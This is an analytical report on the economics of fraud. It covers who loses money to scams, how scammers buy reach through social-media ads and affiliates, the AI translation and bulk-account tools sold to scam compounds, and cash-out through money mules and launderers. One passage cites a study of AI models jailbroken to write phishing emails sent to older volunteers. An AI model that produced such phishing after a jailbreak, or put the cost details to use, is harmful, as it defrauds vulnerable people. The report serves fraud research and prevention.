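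## What separates people who lose money from people who do not?

People who pay scammers may be lonely, worried about money or distracted when the scam arrives. If so, a scammer does best by contacting many people many times, so that he reaches some of them at a bad moment. Or they may be unable to see the signs of a scam, in which case he gains more by making those signs harder to see.

### Ignored, answered or paid

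Surveys are more useful when they compare three groups of people whom scammers contacted: those who ignored the attempt, those who engaged but kept their money, and those who paid. Many surveys instead compare people who lost money with the general public, which can make people look resistant when they have never received the scam.

In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. They found that 47% had ignored the scam, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money, though these shares varied widely between scams. Marguerite DeLiema has since led many of the other large American studies of victims, so much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers.

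| Scam | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, among those who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchase | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Tech support | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| Fake cheque | 64% | 22% | 34% |
| Job offer | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Prize or lottery | 59% | 15% | 25% |
| Tax collection | 15% | 3% | 20% |

These percentages don't measure how well each scam works on the public. People may report a threatening call from a fake tax collector even if they hung up, but hardly anyone reports a suspicious online shop they didn't buy from, so purchase scams probably look more successful than they are. Under 2% of the more than 90,000 people the researchers invited took part, and those who had lost money reported a median loss of $600, compared with $152 in the bureau's figures for 2018.

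The survey is more useful for comparing people who faced the same kind of scam. *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this with 1,375 of the responses and found that a factor can matter at one stage of a scam and not at the next. Lonely people were more likely to respond to scams that promised a job, a prize or a romance, but those who responded were no more likely to pay than others who responded. With threats, such as a fake tax debt, lonely people were more likely both to respond and to pay.

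### Money worries and isolation

In the 2019 survey, 38% of people who had lost money said they probably or certainly couldn't find $2,000 for an emergency, compared with 20% of those who had not. Among people who responded to scams promising a reward, both those who couldn't raise $2,000 and those with higher incomes were more likely to pay, so being short of cash may matter more than having a low income.

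The survey took place after the scams, however, and losing several hundred dollars can itself leave someone short of cash. Evidence on shocks such as illness or losing a job has the same weakness. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier surveys in which victims reported more of these events than non-victims did, but notes that some of the events may have followed the fraud.

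DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed 823 people aged 60 or over. US postal inspectors had intercepted money that their households had recently posted to a mail scam. For each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale, people reported 46% more scam payments in the past year. Those who couldn't raise $2,000 reported 30% more than those who could. But people who lived with someone, or often saw friends and family, reported about as many payments as those who didn't.

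Feeling lonely may therefore matter more than being alone, but loneliness may also result from fraud. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a 2026 systematic review, describes victims who withdrew from other people out of shame and a loss of trust.

The evidence on having someone to consult is mixed. Among people in the 2019 survey who engaged with a scammer, those who had nobody to discuss it with were more likely to lose money. A fifth of those who engaged said an organisation, such as a bank or a shop selling gift cards, had tried to stop the scam, and 51% of that group kept their money. Yet among the older people in the mail-scam households, asking trusted people for financial advice made no clear difference. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that scammers may have told their targets to keep the offer secret. Some people may also have started asking for advice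 because they had already lost money.

### Knowing the scam

People who already knew about a scam were much less likely to lose money to it. In the 2019 survey, 9% of people who had heard of the scam beforehand lost money, compared with 34% of those who hadn't.

An experiment with real payments found a much smaller effect. In *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization*, DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024) randomly divided the addresses of older people who had sent money to mail scams into three groups. One group got a letter from postal inspectors that told them they had paid a scam and explained how to spot others. Another got the letter and five more mailings, two weeks apart. The third got nothing. Inspectors then spent four months intercepting mail on its way to scammers to see who paid again. The single letter reduced the rate of repeat victimisation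 by 8.6%, and the series of mailings by 22.4%.

These people had all paid at least once, so they may have been harder to persuade than most. The letters also gave general advice, whereas the survey asked about the specific scam. But the survey probably exaggerates the effect of knowledge. People who follow news about scams may be more careful in other ways, and someone who has lost money has a reason to say they had never heard of the scam.

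Even if knowing about scams strongly protected people from losing money, we would learn little from that about how much realism matters. Someone who knows that the tax office doesn't take payment in gift cards can reject a flawless call as easily as a clumsy one, because they recognise the story.

### Confidence, beliefs and warnings

The evidence that overconfident people lose more money is slight. In the analysis by DeLiema and colleagues, people who thought they were good at managing everyday money were more likely to pay when a scammer threatened them. But a pilot for a later survey found no link between losses and people's general confidence in their own abilities.

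That later survey, reported in *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), questioned 3,087 American adults online in October 2023 and found that 19% had lost money to a scam in the previous year. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the predicted rate was 21% for the quarter of people who believed most strongly that one person's gain is another's loss, and 14% for the quarter who believed it least. The figures were the same for the belief that the world is unfair. The researchers acknowledge that being defrauded may have changed what people believe.

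Overconfident people might also dismiss warnings. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) showed 78 people eight chats, half of them scams. Some participants also saw a score for how likely each chat was to be a scam and a prediction of what a scammer would write next. This group judged 95.2% of the chats correctly, compared with 89.6% for the others.

A fake job offer was the hardest scam to spot. Participants under 25 did about 22 percentage points worse on it than those aged 25 to 44, and they were much less likely to call the AI's help useful. Tan and colleagues conclude that the people most at risk are often the least receptive to AI support.

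This is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. It comes from one invented chat, and only 42 participants, not all of them under 25, saw the AI's help. The young participants also did better with the help than without it, so they seem to have used it even though they rated it poorly. Real warnings might work less well, because the researchers prepared the predictions themselves and set the scores using the correct answers.

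### Do the predictors replicate?

The US Health and Retirement Study has followed older Americans since 1992, so researchers can check whether the same factors predict fraud in different years. DeLiema and colleagues used its surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 and found no factor that reliably predicted fraud in all three. When they combined the surveys, people who were younger, male, better educated or depressed reported more fraud.

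Depression has been linked to fraud more consistently than most factors. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* summarises two large American studies in which depressed people reported more fraud. Their findings on education conflicted, with victims having less education than other people in one study and more in the other.

Most of this research can't separate causes from consequences. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using answers people gave before the fraud. In 2018, 304 people in the Health and Retirement Study answered six questions about how financially vulnerable they felt. By 2022, 12.5% of those with high scores had reported fraud, compared with 4.8% of those with middling scores and 1.9% of those with low scores. Each extra point on the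 scale, which runs from 6 to 18, was associated with 62% higher odds of fraud. Age, income and education did not predict fraud.

Only 19 people reported fraud, and the survey didn't define it, so some may have counted failed attempts. Still, the result suggests that part of what makes people vulnerable lasts for years.

It also suggests that a scammer would struggle to choose victims in advance. The area under the ROC curve for these scores was 0.70, well below the 0.9 in Herley's main example. If a scammer somehow had the scores and contacted only the highest-scoring third, he would need about half as many contacts per victim, but he would miss 7 of the 19 people who later reported fraud. If contacting people costs almost nothing, he would do better to contact everyone.

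### Age and the amount lost

Researchers disagree about whether older people are the easy victims they are often thought to be. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*, found no consensus. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, also left open whether older people are especially susceptible to online fraud.

Age does not affect the chance of losing money and the amount lost in the same way. In a US government survey of fraud in 2011, cited by DeLiema and colleagues, 14.3% of people aged 45 to 54 said they had been victims in the past year, compared with 6.5% of those aged 75 or over.

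Older people may be less willing to admit that they lost money to fraud, or may not know that they did. In the survey of households that had mailed money to scammers, 36% of respondents reported no fraud losses in the past year. Some of them may have been telling the truth, since the intercepted payment could have been sent more than a year earlier or by someone else in the household.

Scammers' own records avoid this problem. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) describes databases that investigators seized from four mail scams, two offering fake prizes and two fake psychic readings. The databases list 1.38 million people who paid at least once between 1999 and 2018. People in their 80s made up less than 15% of the victims whose age was known but lost nearly 30% of the money. Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their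 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again, while those under 30 were 24% less likely.

Most payments were about $20 to $30, so older victims probably lost more because they paid more often. The records don't include people who threw the letters away, so they can't show whether older people were more likely to pay at all. In the loss equation, age therefore has a clearer effect on the average total each victim sends than on the share of people who pay. Prize and psychic letters may appeal to a different age group from fake job offers.

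There has been little research on how older people respond to AI-written scams. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a Californian seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. The click rate per email was 4.5%, close to the rate for the generic emails at Braunschweig.

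The experiment included no younger people and no human-written emails, so it can't show whether age or AI made any difference. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### Bad moments or missed signs?

Susceptibility is how likely a person is to fall for a given scam at a given time. To see why the time matters, suppose a scammer contacts the same 1,000 people every month for a year, and each month 10 of them are vulnerable enough to pay.

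| | The same 10 people every month | A random 10 people each month |
|---|---|---|
| Victims after one month | 10 | 10 |
| Victims after a year | 10 | about 114 |
| Payments over the year | 120 | 120 |

The scammer gets 120 payments either way. But if the same people are always vulnerable, he can stop contacting the other 990 after the first month. If vulnerability comes and goes, he has to keep contacting everyone, so his income depends on wide reach.

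In the hospital phishing tests that Ho and colleagues analysed, the best lure had a click rate of 30.8%, but after eight months 56% of staff had clicked at least once. If the same staff had always been the vulnerable ones, that share could hardly have risen above 30.8%. If every click had been pure chance, at the average rate across the lures, it would have been about 66%. The comparison is rough, but the people who clicked must have changed a good deal from one email to the next. Some may have been busy or tired that day, or different stories may have appealed to different people. Either way, sending more emails with more varied stories caught people whom a single email would have missed.

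Payments to the mail scams were far more concentrated. According to the National Institute of Justice, 62% of the victims paid more than once. Fewer than 1 in 10 paid more than 20 times, but they provided 62% of the money. They lost an average of $1,771 each, compared with about $104 for everyone else. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) looked at the 10,000 people who had paid most often. They were 78 years old on average, and each had paid between 82 and 562 times.

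A passing lapse cannot explain 82 payments from one person, but the scammers may have caused some of this concentration by writing more often to people who had already paid. That could also explain why the average gap between payments fell from 201 days after the first payment to 20 days among people who had paid more than 20 times. A passing lapse better fits the 38% who paid only once, although some of them may have learned from the experience.

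Failing to notice signs of fraud seems to play some part. DeLiema and colleagues found that, in every type of scam with enough victims to test, people who thought the scammer seemed official were more likely to lose money. Among people who engaged but kept their money, 71% said something had felt wrong. A more convincing scam might have raised fewer of those doubts.

However, people gave these answers after the scam, and those who had paid had a reason to remember the scammer as convincing. One participant said their phone had displayed the name "Apple" while they were having trouble with their computer. The fake caller ID was realistic, but it might not have worked if the computer had been running well.

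People can also usually see the signs when they are calm and looking for them. Without any help, at least 94% of participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues recognised the fake official, the investment scam and the romance scam, but only 64% recognised the fake job offer. Knowing the signs isn't always enough in a real scam. One person in the 2019 survey suspected a scam "very early on" but continued anyway.

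Overall, the data suggest that losing money depends more on a person's circumstances at the time than on an inability to see the signs, which favours reach. The frequent payers are an important exception, because a scammer who has found them gains more by writing to them again than by looking for new people. Realism could still matter. A worried or tired person may overlook an obvious flaw, and a message with fewer flaws might also fool people who are only slightly distracted.

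Surveys of victims can't settle the question. In the mail-scam households, people who opened all their mail, entered prize draws and answered unknown callers reported more scam payments, as expected if reach matters. But *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared what 934 known victims reported with the payments that inspectors had intercepted. Those habits and loneliness predicted only the reported payments, while being a woman and having little social contact predicted only the intercepted ones. Buying lottery tickets and being willing to take financial risks predicted both.

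People could report any kind of fraud, but inspectors intercepted only mail. Even so, a researcher's conclusions about who is at risk would have depended on which of the two measures they used. Neither measure recorded what was happening in people's lives on the day they paid.

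## How do scammers reach people, and what limits them?

If many people are vulnerable only on certain days, a scammer earns more by reaching them more often. How often he can reach them depends on the channel. Email providers filter his messages, social networks ban his accounts, and advertising costs him money.

### Losses by channel

Americans who report a scam to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can say how the scammer first reached them. The table combines dollar losses from Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) with shares of reports from the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

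| First contact | Losses reported for 2025 | Share of reports with a loss | Main limits on volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | $2.1 billion | 28% | Account bans, advertising prices, identity checks |
| Website or app | $1.1 billion | 31% | Getting people to visit |
| Phone call | $1.1 billion | 11% | Call blocking, supply of numbers, staff |
| Text message | $639 million | 7% | Network filters, sender registration, supply of numbers |
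| Email | $569 million | 10% | Spam filters, blocked web domains |

Phone scams cost people as much in total as scams on websites and apps, but drew about a third as many reports, so the average phone victim lost nearly three times as much. Reach can achieve little by itself. Texts were the most common contact method across all fraud reports, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, but they started only 7% of the scams in which someone lost money.

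The five methods account for about $5.5 billion of the $15.9 billion in total reported losses. The rest presumably comes from reports that named another method or none. The total excludes unreported losses, and the FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced fraud complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau.

Nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam said it began on social media, which leaves at most about 40% for dating apps and everything else. The FTC doesn't give a separate figure for dating apps.

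Scammers on social media can buy ads, or post and send messages for free from ordinary accounts. More than 40% of people who lost money to a scam on social media had ordered something they saw in an ad. Investment scams accounted for $1.1 billion, more than half the money lost, and often began with an ad or a post.

Scammers can also take over a real account. A Reuters story reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes (*Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*) describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account began promoting a cryptocurrency scheme. A former army officer who trusted her lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues also lost money. The recruiter estimates that Meta, Facebook's owner, received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. The scammer could reach only her contacts, but could pass as their friend without faking anything.

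### 350 million emails and 28 sales

Spamalytics, a 2008 study, measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its pharmacy advertisements to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised shop.

Over 26 days, Storm sent nearly 350 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. About 10,500 people visited the shop and 28 tried to buy something, or roughly 1 for every 12 million emails sent. Their orders came to about $2,700.

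Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, or less than a hundredth of a cent each. At this conversion rate, a pharmacy paying that price would have spent more than $25,000 to earn $2,700. The researchers suspected that the campaign made money only because Storm's owners were running it themselves.

These customers wanted pills and weren't necessarily being scammed, so the sales rate can't be applied to fraud. But the experiment shows why finding a customer can be expensive even when each message is cheap. When almost nobody responds, the scammer has to pay for millions of messages to find one customer.

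### What a call centre pays for a victim

A leak from two groups of scam call centres gives more recent prices. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Scam Empire*, reporters used the leak to trace about 32,000 people who had "invested" at least $275 million since 2021. The centres bought their prospects from marketers called affiliates, and the leaked files include the affiliates' invoices.

*THE HUNT*, by Qurium, a digital forensics group that worked on the leak, describes the process in one of the two groups, the Sapphire network. An affiliate advertises an invented investment product, such as "Quantum AI", mostly on social media and often using a celebrity's name. Anyone interested fills in a form with their phone number. An agent then calls to guide them through a first deposit of about $250. About 1 in 14 people who sign up make that deposit.

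The call centre then pays the affiliate about $1,000, four times what the victim has just sent, because it expects to take at least $14,000 from the average depositor. That estimate may be too high, since the totals for both groups average about $8,600 per victim. The affiliate's fee also depends on where the victim lives. In one report described by Qurium (2025), it was $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard.

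Sapphire paid affiliates at least $11 million over 12 months. Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire* puts Sapphire's spending on phone services at €1 million or more since late 2020. Both figures are minimums, but they suggest that Sapphire spent roughly 40 times as much each year on finding people to call as on calling them, excluding agents' wages.

The first stage of the scam wasn't especially realistic. Qurium's *THE MILKING* reports that the first call often confused victims because the agent's company had a different name from the website where they had signed up. Agents in noisy call centres told people that the loud music protected their privacy. People paid anyway, but we don't know how many others hung up because of these flaws, so a more polished operation might have got more than 1 in 14 to pay.

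The agents also asked people their nationality and refused Americans, Germans, Israelis and Russians. Qurium thinks the risk of lawsuits explains most of these exclusions. So the network gave up some of the richest populations it could have reached, for reasons unrelated to sending messages or writing them well.

### Buying reach from Meta

Much of the marketing money in the leak went on social media advertising. The largest seller of these ads is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to internal documents seen by Reuters, Meta estimated that in late 2024 its users saw 15 billion ads a day that showed clear signs of being scams, plus 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day. Meta expected ads for scams and banned goods to bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

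Meta told Reuters that the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. It also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Advertisers on Meta bid against each other for space, so a scammer's reach depends on their budget and on whether Meta lets them bid. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold a higher price, to make their ads less profitable. Meta says scam reports fell after it introduced this penalty.

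The advertising system also helps the scammer find responsive people. It chooses ads according to each user's interests, so someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them. Herley's scammer had to use an implausible story to sort his audience, whereas Facebook does some of the sorting for its advertisers, although not everyone who clicks will pay.

Horwitz tested the system in November 2025 with a budget of about $300. His ads offered a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He bought them through agencies that charged $30 or less to set up an account and didn't object when he said he planned to break Meta's rules. More than 20,000 people saw the ads, well over 100 clicked, and more than three dozen got in touch.

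The ads cost about $8 per enquiry. If 7% of the people who enquired had deposited money, as at Sapphire, each depositor would have cost about $120, far less than the $1,000 that Sapphire paid. But 7% is probably too high for this group, because asking a question is a smaller step than giving a salesman your phone number. Some of the ads also ran in India and Brazil, where Meta's tools suggested that responses would be cheaper. Affiliates also have to make a profit and replace accounts that Meta shuts down, so they charge more than the ads alone cost.

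An ad auction also lets a scammer use realism to gain reach. The most he can bid for each view depends on how much he earns from the average viewer. If a more convincing website doubled the share of viewers who end up paying, he could bid up to twice as much and win ad space he used to lose. Better writing in an email, by contrast, earns him more from the same list of recipients.

### When someone cuts the contact

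Taiwan tried to cut off scammers' access to advertising by requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities. The rule first covered financial advertisers, and in 2024 Taiwan extended it to all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that each unverified scam ad could cost the company $180,000, and concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than breaking the rule.

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. Meta's tests found a much smaller immediate effect, with scam ads falling by up to 29% in the markets that required verification. The ministry counted particular kinds of ad over a longer period, during which it also started scanning ads with its own AI system and set up a website for reporting them. None of these figures measures how much money people lost.

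Many of the ads moved to other countries. Scammers usually choose several countries for a campaign, and when Meta's system couldn't show an ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often in the others. Meta's staff concluded that the harm moved with the ads. Reuters doesn't report how much of the harm moved, so we can't compare Taiwan's gain with other countries' losses.

Meta's crackdown on Chinese advertisers shows how quickly scam ads return. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, which it says was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. The share includes gambling and pornography as well as fraud, but the rebound suggests that these advertisers had plenty of ads ready and that only Meta's enforcement had kept them from running.

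Singapore publishes the best figures for checking whether scams move between channels. This table uses police statistics for the first half of each year, from ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) and Scam.sg's *Mid-Year Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025).

| First contact | Cases, early 2024 | Cases, early 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 7,726 | 5,913 | −23% |
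| Messaging apps | 8,358 | 4,670 | −44% |
| Phone calls | 2,763 | 3,204 | +16% |
| Online shopping platforms | 2,922 | 1,915 | −34% |
| Other websites | 983 | 992 | +1% |

Some scammers may have switched from messaging apps to the phone, but phone scams rose by only 441 cases, while cases on the three shrinking channels fell by about 6,500. On social media, cases rose by 37.8% on TikTok over the whole of 2025 and fell on every other platform, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

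In the first half of 2025, the total number of cases fell by 26.0% but losses fell by only 12.6%, so the average loss per case rose about 18%. The scams that disappeared must have been mostly smaller ones, or else the remaining scammers were getting more from each victim.

A year later, in the first half of 2026, cases fell by another 14.4% and losses by 17.9%. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) attributes these declines partly to measures that stop scammers from reaching people, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation. Several measures overlapped, so the totals don't show how much each one contributed. Online shopping scams rose by 19.3% to 3,865 cases, according to Marketing-Interactive, but they had little effect on total losses because the average loss was only about S$2,150.

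Singapore had already restricted text messages. Since January 2023, organisations that send texts under a name have had to register it, and phones label messages from unregistered names as likely scams. In early 2025, texts weren't among the five most common contact methods, so fewer than 992 of the 19,665 cases started with one. Texts may always have been less important there than in the United States. In any case, the total number of scams kept rising until 2024. In the first half of that year, about 60% of cases came through social media and messaging apps, which a register of text senders doesn't cover.

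Together, these cases suggest that blocking scammers in one channel or country helps mainly when they find the alternatives harder to use. Meta now plans to verify advertisers more widely and wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% (PPC Land, 2026). That would leave scammers fewer places to move blocked ads.

Governments are pressing Meta to do more about scam ads. Fortune (2026) reports that Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May, alleging that it knowingly profits from them. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) listed advertiser verification among the steps Meta should take. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam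 ads in the past year.

Realism could weaken these identity checks. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers were using AI to make fake documents in case Meta asked for them. Victims may never see these forgeries, but a good one lets the scammer reach more people.

### What AI adds to reach

*Deceptive by Design*, the C4ADS investigation of software used in scam compounds, describes one program gangs can buy, KT Smart Translation, which connects to 14 social media and messaging platforms and translates chats between more than 100 languages. It also stores the chats and can translate them into Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking boss can supervise conversations in languages he doesn't know.

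Translation also lets gangs recruit more widely, since workers no longer have to speak the victim's language. The call centres in the leak organised their agents into language desks, including English, Spanish, French and Russian, and could sell only in languages their staff spoke. Text translation removes most of that limit for gangs that work by chat, but less of it for those that work by phone.

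Scamming people in a new language isn't always profitable. Suppose translation lets the scammer in the earlier example reach another million people in a poorer country. As before, 1% reply and 2% of those pay, but each victim can send only $200, so he takes in $40,000. The 10,000 conversations would cost him $200,000 with human workers at $20 each, but $1,000 with software at $0.10 each. Much of the value of translation therefore depends on what each conversation costs.

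The second thing gangs can buy is a large supply of accounts. 007TG, a vendor whose tools scammers in the Philippines used, offered 13 products. They included:

- virtual phone numbers for registering accounts
- a separate internet address for each account, which makes a ban less likely
- bulk messages sent from many accounts with one click
- a way to keep customer data when a platform bans an account

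The software used AI to translate messages and write automatic replies, but most of the functions on this list don't need AI. Scammers were already running accounts in bulk before ChatGPT came out. In 2022, Meta found a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers and sent millions of messages a week. C4ADS relied largely on the vendors' websites and code, which show what the software was built to do but not how many accounts stay active or how many people read the messages.

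Vendors can disappear as well. 007TG shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers. Web pages that had advertised it then sent visitors to Haiwang SCRM, a similar tool. Chinese authorities had seized Haiwang SCRM's website for criminal activity.

AI also makes it easy to produce many versions of an advertisement. When Horwitz placed his test ads, Meta's system suggested 10 variants with AI-generated people and new text, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to test them all and spend his money on the best performer. He declined because some of the new claims were false. A scammer would have no such reason to decline, and the hospital phishing tests suggest that a better story can multiply the number of people who respond. Many slightly different ads may also be harder for a platform to recognise as copies.

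Finally, scammers can get better contact lists. 007TG's EchoData checked which phone numbers were in use on WhatsApp or Telegram, so a gang could avoid messaging unused ones. C4ADS doesn't say that EchoData used AI for this. A scammer also can't tell from an active number whether its owner would pay.

### Was contact already cheap enough?

One objection to the argument that reach drives losses is that scammers already had plenty of reach before generative AI. Meta's estimates add up to 37 billion scam ads and attempts a day, or about 12 for each of its roughly three billion users. Someone who ignores 12 scams a day may well ignore 24, and the extra ones may make them more wary.

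Losses reported to the FTC from scams that began on social media rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022 and $2.1 billion in 2025. They had already more than quadrupled by the time ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and they grew another 75% over the next three years. Many other things changed over this period, including how much time people spent online during the pandemic, so these figures can't isolate the effect of AI. But they show that reach and losses could grow very quickly without it.

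The leaked invoices are some evidence against this objection. A message costs almost nothing to send, but Sapphire paid about $1,000 for each person who made a deposit, and it spent at least a tenth of the money it stole on marketing. If contact had been so cheap and plentiful, Sapphire could have paid much less. Part of the price must be the affiliates' profit, and some of it probably compensates them for working with criminals. The rest pays for people's attention, which platforms limit and sell.

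AI can lower what a single scammer pays for attention, by writing ads that more people click on or by letting them work in a language where few others compete. It helps scammers less as a group, because writing more ads doesn't create more space to show them. If every gang uses AI, they bid against each other for the same users, and the platform keeps part of what they gain.

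## Can scammers collect the money they are sent?

Besides realism and reach, scammers' ability to collect the money could limit losses. If banks close a scammer's accounts once he has taken a certain amount, a more convincing message or a larger audience will not earn him any more.

### From the victim's account to the scammer's

A scammer collects payments through a money mule, someone who receives the money and passes it on, because giving victims his own account number would lead the police to him. According to the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, criminals recruit mules through emails, social media and job ads. The work may look like a home-based job as a "transfer manager" who keeps a percentage of each payment.

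The victim's bank can try to recall a transfer, but this works only while the money is still in the mule's account. *Following the Fraud*, a study of mules by the British security think tank RUSI, found that the money sometimes stays there for 15 minutes or less.

In its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the FBI tells victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately. The FBI also contacts banks itself in urgent cases. It did so 3,900 times in 2025, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the share was 61% for transfers within the United States, which implies about 52% for transfers abroad. But these cases averaged about $300,000 each, and victims probably reported them unusually quickly. In the same year, people reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud alone.

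Mules can be victims too. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property sent $1.3 million to an account named in a fake email. The account's owner had fallen for a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The bank froze the account. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the city's bank recalled the money because of the earlier freeze. The scammers may have reused the account because they had few others that could take such a large payment, or because they didn't know about the freeze.

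Victims can also pay by buying gift cards in a shop and reading out the codes. The scammer then doesn't need a bank account, but each card holds a fairly small sum. Prepaid and gift cards made up 31% of the payments that victims aged 17 or under reported to the FBI, more than any other method.

No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment once the victim has sent it. But most people keep their savings in a bank, so the money has to leave the bank first. *The business of exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study of the finances of scam compounds, found that much of the money still enters and leaves the laundering system through banks.

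### When mules were scarcer than passwords

The argument that cash-out is the bottleneck is older than generative AI. In 2010, thieves had millions of stolen passwords and other login details, but Florêncio and Herley (2010) argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* that the difficulty of cashing out was what limited theft from bank accounts.

A US bank can trace and reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. The thief therefore sends the money to a mule, who sends it on by a method that can't be reversed. By the time the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule has already sent the money on and has to cover the loss, rather than the account holder.

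Suppose a gang has 1,000 stolen passwords but only 10 mules, each of whom can handle one theft. The gang still carries out 10 thefts if better security halves the number of stolen passwords, but only 5 if it loses half its mules. Florêncio and Herley concluded that making mules harder to recruit was the only effective way to reduce this kind of fraud.

jabenninghoff (2012), in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, reports an objection from the journalist Brian Krebs, who said the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear the loss themselves. That changes who loses the money, but the thief still needs a mule.

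The argument fits scams less well than password theft. A customer whose password was stolen can say they never made the payment, but a scam victim did make it, and US banks have generally not had to refund such payments. The scammer still needs an account that can't be traced to him, but he has less reason to fear that the bank will take the money back.

A year later, *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, identified a bottleneck in how spammers collect payment. The researchers followed spam for drugs, replica goods and software from the email to the sale, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks processed the card payments. A handful of banks handled 95% of the trade. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) puts the number of banks at three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis. Changing banks was expensive, so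 spammers rarely did it.

Cutting off card processing looks like an ideal way to stop spammers who sell goods, but Virus Bulletin warned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Also, unlike most scammers, these sellers took card payments and nearly always delivered the goods once a payment went through. Scammers who ask for bank transfers or cryptocurrency don't need a bank to process cards.

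### What launderers charge

Scammers can now hire someone else to collect the money. A 2025 New York Times investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian marketplace that ran on the messaging app Telegram. Its brokers supplied money mules in many countries. The brokers paid a deposit to the marketplace, which could compensate the scammer if a mule ran off with the money.

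Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that the amount laundered rose from $10 billion in 2020 to $82 billion in 2025, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. These totals cover all kinds of crime and don't measure how hard it was for scammers to find a launderer.

Launderers' fees are a guide to how hard it is for scammers to collect the money. When the victim is American, the broker and money mules typically take 15%, so the scammer gets $34,000 of a $40,000 payment. In China, where police have arrested thousands of people since 2020, launderers charge up to 60%.

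In the invented scam with 10,000 conversations and $400,000 in payments, those fees would have the following effect.

| Launderers' share | Scammer receives | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.10 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $200,000 | $399,000 |
| 15% | $340,000 | $140,000 | $339,000 |
| 60% | $160,000 | −$40,000 | $159,000 |

If launderers charge 15%, their fee is an ordinary business expense, perhaps not much larger than the Sapphire call centres' marketing bill. If they charge 60%, the scam loses money when people hold the conversations but still makes a good profit when software does. Automating the conversations therefore lets scammers tolerate higher laundering fees, which makes it harder for the police to put them out of business by driving those fees up.

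These are prices for gangs with access to an organised market. A lone scammer who doesn't know any launderers may find cash-out much harder.

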